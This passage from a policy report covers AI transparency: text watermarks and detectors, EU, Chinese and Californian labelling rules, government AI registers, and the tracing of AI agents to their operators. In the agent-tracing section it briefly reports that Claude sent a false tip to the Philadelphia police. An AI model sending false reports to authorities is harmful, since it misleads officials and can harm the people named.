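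Even a correct detection doesn't prove that someone had a model write their text. Anthropic says that its detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even though the ideas are the author's. Someone can also insert the word "not" into a marked paragraph of medical advice and pass it on, and the altered text will still carry the company's mark. Puccetti finds a trade-off, since marks that survive editing allow this kind of forgery, while unforgeable signatures are easy to remove.

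### Detectors that need no watermark

Services such as Pangram and GPTZero do not need a watermark key. Their developers train a classifier to distinguish human from machine-written text, so it can be used on the output of models that do not watermark their text.

Early detectors of machine-written text performed poorly. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. That same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they rarely misclassified essays by American schoolchildren.

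The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had rates of false alarms and missed AI texts close to zero, even for passages under 50 words, while the open-source detector did far worse. That result is over a year old and predates the models people use now, so a school should ask for newer figures on the kind of text it checks.

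Dao and colleagues correctly object that these classifiers have no guaranteed limit on false alarms, but their own results show that a watermark's guarantee may not hold either. For an accused student, a false-alarm rate measured recently on similar essays is more useful than a theoretical one. Neither kind of detector should be used to decide a case without other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay.

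### Who may use the detector

A public detector would help cheats as well as teachers, because anyone could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. OpenAI is giving researchers access first. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can apply for its private preview, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

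Students do not have access to the detector, so a university could accuse a student based on a test she cannot repeat. At a minimum, the university should give her the score, the length of the passage and the detector's measured error rate, and let an independent person with access run the test again.

### Article 50(2): marks for machines

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. That qualification matters for text because none of the five approaches Puccetti examined (watermarks, structural marks, metadata, logs of past output and detectors that don't rely on marks) met every requirement. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing, but the Act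 doesn't define where assistance ends.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that most content needs at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark, but free-form text needs only a watermark, and none if it is under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many emails, product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that, so a campaign could fill a comment section with machine-written posts that the code does not require anyone to mark.

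Signatories must also offer a detector, in principle free of charge. However, the law firm PLMJ notes that the code restricts watermark detection for free-form text to specialists. At present, someone who suspects that an article is machine-written has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service. The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the code's section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

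Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had a transition period that ended on 2 December. It is too early to tell how many providers met the deadline. Anthropic now also lists text watermarks for its older models, but warns that six of them may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

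### Article 50(4): labels for people

Readers can't see a watermark, so Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial or manipulated images, audio or video. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a private letter or a student's essay needs no label. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission reads "matters of public interest" broadly, to include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments open to public debate.

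The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to be substantive, and the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after sign-off. Under the code, a publisher names the responsible person and documents its review procedures, but doesn't have to record the review of each text. Munch (2026) adds in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

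This rule is sensible for a newspaper with a reputation and a legal department, because readers know whom to blame for an error. It is weak against a website that publishes hundreds of articles a day and names an editor who can't have read them. Without a record for each article, an inspector would have to argue from the number of articles that nobody had reviewed them properly.

### China and California

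China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to add a visible label to generated images, audio and video, and to generated text that could be mistaken for human work. Providers must also put an invisible label in the file's metadata. People who post such content have to declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and warn readers about content they suspect is machine-generated. A user can ask a provider for output without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules encourage but do not require watermarks, so if someone copies a paragraph and deletes its label, the platform has little to check.

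California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 but does not cover text. Developers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden provenance data into generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and give the public a free detection tool.

| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover text? | Can readers see the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers | Yes, but the code exempts texts under 200 tokens | No |
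| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Only published text on matters of public interest, without editorial review | Yes |
| China | Providers, platforms and people who post | Yes | Yes, unless the user asks for output without a label |
| California | Large developers | No | Only if the user chooses a visible label |

Californians may still receive marked text because of European law. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI, by contrast, began with customers who opted in and with users in the EU.

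## Public records of where AI is used and by whom

A developer's documents describe its product but don't list its customers, so someone who reads everything published about a model still won't know whether her benefits office uses it to sort letters or whether an employer used it to reject her. Several governments therefore publish registers of the AI their own offices use, and the EU and China also require companies to register some products.

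### Three government registers

Two of the best-known registers followed scandals. In 2020 a British algorithm estimated grades for pupils who could not sit their exams and favoured those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives this as one reason for the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021. The Dutch register came after officials wrongly accused thousands of people of childcare benefit fraud, with algorithms playing a central part in picking out suspects (DutchNews.nl, 2024). In the United States, the first Trump administration ordered agencies to list their uses of AI in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law.

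The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments to file a record for any algorithmic tool, including a pilot, that significantly influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. The team that runs the tool fills in the record. The department then removes whatever it could lawfully withhold if someone requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. If it could lawfully refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing.

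The British duty to publish records is government policy, not law. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. This gives the government leverage over new projects, but less over tools already paid for. The commitment also doesn't ensure that the record is accurate.

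| | United Kingdom | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Central departments and agencies that serve the public | Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies | Federal agencies, except Defense and intelligence |
| What obliges them | Policy, tied to budgets | Mostly political commitments | Law and White House instructions |
| Latest count | 125 records, early 2026 | 1,421 descriptions, April 2026 | 3,611 uses, for 2025 |
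| Notable gap | Chatbots that staff use for their own work | Many systems never entered | No separate entries for most common commercial tools |

### The entry for GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the tool's record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. The record names the Government Digital Service (GDS) as the owner, a director as the responsible official and Anthropic as the supplier. It also identifies the model as the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Readers can use that name to find the system card for that model.

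The record describes each step. Software first rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or card number. It then searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages, and Claude writes an answer from them. Another language model checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user then sees the answer with links to the pages. The system also instructs Claude to ignore its training data, but the record doesn't show how often Claude follows this instruction.

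The record is much weaker on accuracy. It describes how the team tested the answers and states that the current version is "beating industry standards", but doesn't give an error rate or name the standards. The test questions are not public. The record offers no appeal because the tool makes no decisions. Someone who misses a tax deadline after a wrong answer can write to the email address in the record or file a freedom of information request for the test results.

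The record also went out of date. In June 2026 it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which access would end. But GDS had opened the chatbot to everyone with the government's app on 26 March, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users by mid-May. Anthropic removed the model named in the record from its own API on 15 June, according to its *Model deprecations*. Amazon may have kept the model available longer, so a reader could not tell from the record which model the chatbot was using.

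### Missing entries

Nobody can tell how complete a register is without a count of the tools that should be in it. The British government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool its departments had identified by March of that year. But Murray acknowledged that there is no single mechanism for counting all the AI tools in use, so the departments were measuring their progress against lists they had drawn up themselves.

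The Netherlands Court of Audit made an independent count in 2024. The 70 government organisations it asked reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Only 5% of these, about 22, were in the register. Not all of the others had to be registered, and many were experiments, but a spokesman for the auditors warned of "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky".

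The Dutch register has since grown, from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 the following April, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Some ministries set modest goals, though. The economics ministry wanted each of its organisations to have published at least one high-impact algorithm by the end of 2025, if it had any. Entries can also be incomplete. The entry for a system that checks residents' online declarations to their municipality has "Field not filled in" under impact assessment. In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for registration to become compulsory for government bodies.

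American totals are larger but hard to compare from year to year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105%, from 1,757 uses to 3,611. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* starts from 2,133 uses in 2024, which would make the growth 69%. NASA went from about 18 uses to 425, more than a fifth of the increase on the first count. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the growth probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only about half of the listed uses had reached a pilot or full use.

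The registers are least complete on the way most officials now use language models. British policy exempts civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. In the United States, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial products together on one form, unless a use is "high-impact". These exemptions save a great deal of paperwork, but exempt uses can still affect decisions, for example if a summary omits an objection that would have changed a minister's mind. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, after a freedom of information request, that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI writes.

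Members of parliament can ask about what the registers omit. In UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether the department uses open-weight models from China, and the department answered eight days later that it does not. Citizens can file information requests, but they first have to suspect that there is something worth asking about.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

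The EU's database will include private companies' products. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, providers must register systems intended for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III before putting them on the market. Each entry gives the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and, in most cases, its instructions for use. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems and include summaries of their impact assessments.

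A resident will be able to look up the system her town uses to assess benefit claims, but not the one that rejected her job application, because private employers don't have to register. She will have to rely on the employer's own notice, which the Act requires when a high-risk system helps to make the decision. Police, migration and border systems are registered in a section that only the Commission and national authorities can read.

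Registration was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so in practice the duty to register begins on 2 December 2027.

A provider that thinks its Annex III system is not high-risk must register that conclusion and the reasons for it. New York's hiring law had no such rule, so nobody could tell which employers were exempt and which were ignoring the law. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in 2025, but Parliament and the member states kept it.

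### China's filing system

China combines a public list with an assessment before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering the public any chatbot that could influence public opinion, a category that covers nearly every general chatbot. Companies give the provincial internet regulator their own assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also run their own tests, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, makes the final decision.

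A technical standard from 2024 sets the pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

China's public list gives each service's name, company, province and filing number. It had 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown considerably since. An app built on a filed model must display the model's name and number, so Chinese users can learn which model an app runs on, which European and American companies rarely have to disclose. The assessment standard's first category of unacceptable content is whatever violates "core socialist values", and the regulator doesn't publish test results, so readers can't tell how much of a listed service's assessment concerned safety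 and how much concerned censorship.

### What developers report about use

Developers have the best evidence of how people use their models, but the Stanford index found that most disclose little of it. Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025, using a system called Clio to analyse conversations without staff having to read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, so an analyst might see what share of conversations concerned web design, but not who had them. When Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

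The first Economic Index matched conversations to a US list of occupational tasks. About 37% of the conversations fell under computing and mathematics. In 57%, the person worked with the model, for example to revise a draft, and in 43% the person handed the task over to it.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, also used models to sort messages after removing personal information. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, far less than Anthropic's figure for computing, partly because the two products attract different users and the studies use different categories. Both sets of figures are well over a year old, and agents have since changed what people use these products for.

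Outsiders can check part of the method by repeating OpenAI's test of its classifiers against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. But they can't run a classifier on the private conversations, or find out whether the company looked into an embarrassing category and left it out. An auditor could be allowed to set its own categories and see only the totals, which would protect users just as well. The ChatGPT study also excluded business accounts, so it doesn't show how a ministry or an employer uses the model.

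### Tracing an agent to its operator

A 2021 *Nature* editorial called for someone traceable to be responsible for a machine that argues. A register can identify who is responsible for a government chatbot, but an AI agent visits websites and writes to strangers who don't know which register to consult. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent carry an identifier linked to information such as which system it is and what incidents it has been involved in.

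An AI agent's name is easy to fake, so some companies use digital signatures. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. The signature identifies OpenAI, not the customer who sent the agent, so tracing the customer requires OpenAI's records. This is a reasonable compromise if companies hand over names only when the law requires it. Signatures don't help identify people who run an open-weight agent on their own computers and leave its requests unsigned. Websites could restrict unsigned visitors, but this would also affect harmless ones.

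The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records 45 fields of information on each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public sources and correspondence with developers. It found that most don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that this complicates fraud detection for online shops and makes it harder to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. The Philadelphia police had the same problem with the false tip that Claude sent them in July. A signature could have shown the tip's origin immediately if their website had checked for one.

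The AI Agent Index found no public information for 198 of its 1,350 fields. Safety fields were less than a fifth of the total but accounted for 135 of the blanks. Of the 13 agents with what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A blank doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but the index reports that only 23% had responded by publication. The entries describe the agents as they were at the end of 2025, and many have changed since.

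### Internal use of unreleased models

No public register covers models that developers use only internally, and California keeps the risk summaries it receives confidential. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

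Developers may want to keep their research methods from rivals, but they have less reason to hide when staff began using a new model, what kinds of work it does, whether it can run code without approval, and who can shut it down. These facts would help a legislator decide whether rules that first apply when a model is released come too late. Developers could give the rest to a regulator in confidence, including how much of the company's computing power the model controls.

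### Challenges and corrections

Registers have led to some corrections, mostly because professionals read them. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. A few months later it checked the two cybersecurity uses that the Department of Homeland Security had listed and found that one wasn't AI. The department agreed to improve its checks.

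Missing entries in a public register can also put pressure on agencies to publish. In late 2024 the *Guardian* reported that many British departments had listed nothing, as ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* recounts. By May 2025, central government had published 26 records within a few months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government was already preparing the rollout, so the article doesn't account for all of the increase. But the *Guardian* could report the gaps only because there was a public list to check. Australia has no central list of its agencies' AI statements, so finding the missing ones takes a research project.

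In January 2024, journalists noticed that the Justice Department's AI inventory listed an FBI project involving Amazon's Rekognition. In 2020, Amazon had banned police from using the service to compare faces. The company replied that nothing in the entry showed a breach of the ban, and the entry was too short to settle the matter. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute said that the department's latest inventory still makes it very hard to tell how good the tools are or who oversees them.

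Bigger victories have come without a register. In 2020, for example, the British Home Office dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners took the department to court. Cases in which an ordinary resident used a register entry to get a decision reversed are hard to find. One reason is that police and border systems, which can do people the most harm, are the most likely to be exempted from registers or described vaguely.

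Another reason is that few people know the registers exist. In March 2026, GDS studied whether the British records increase public understanding and trust, but its *Working in the open* mentions the study without giving the results. Los Angeles diners saw hygiene grades because restaurants had to post them in the window. A government office could likewise print a link to the register entry next to the appeal instructions on every decision letter an AI tool helped produce.
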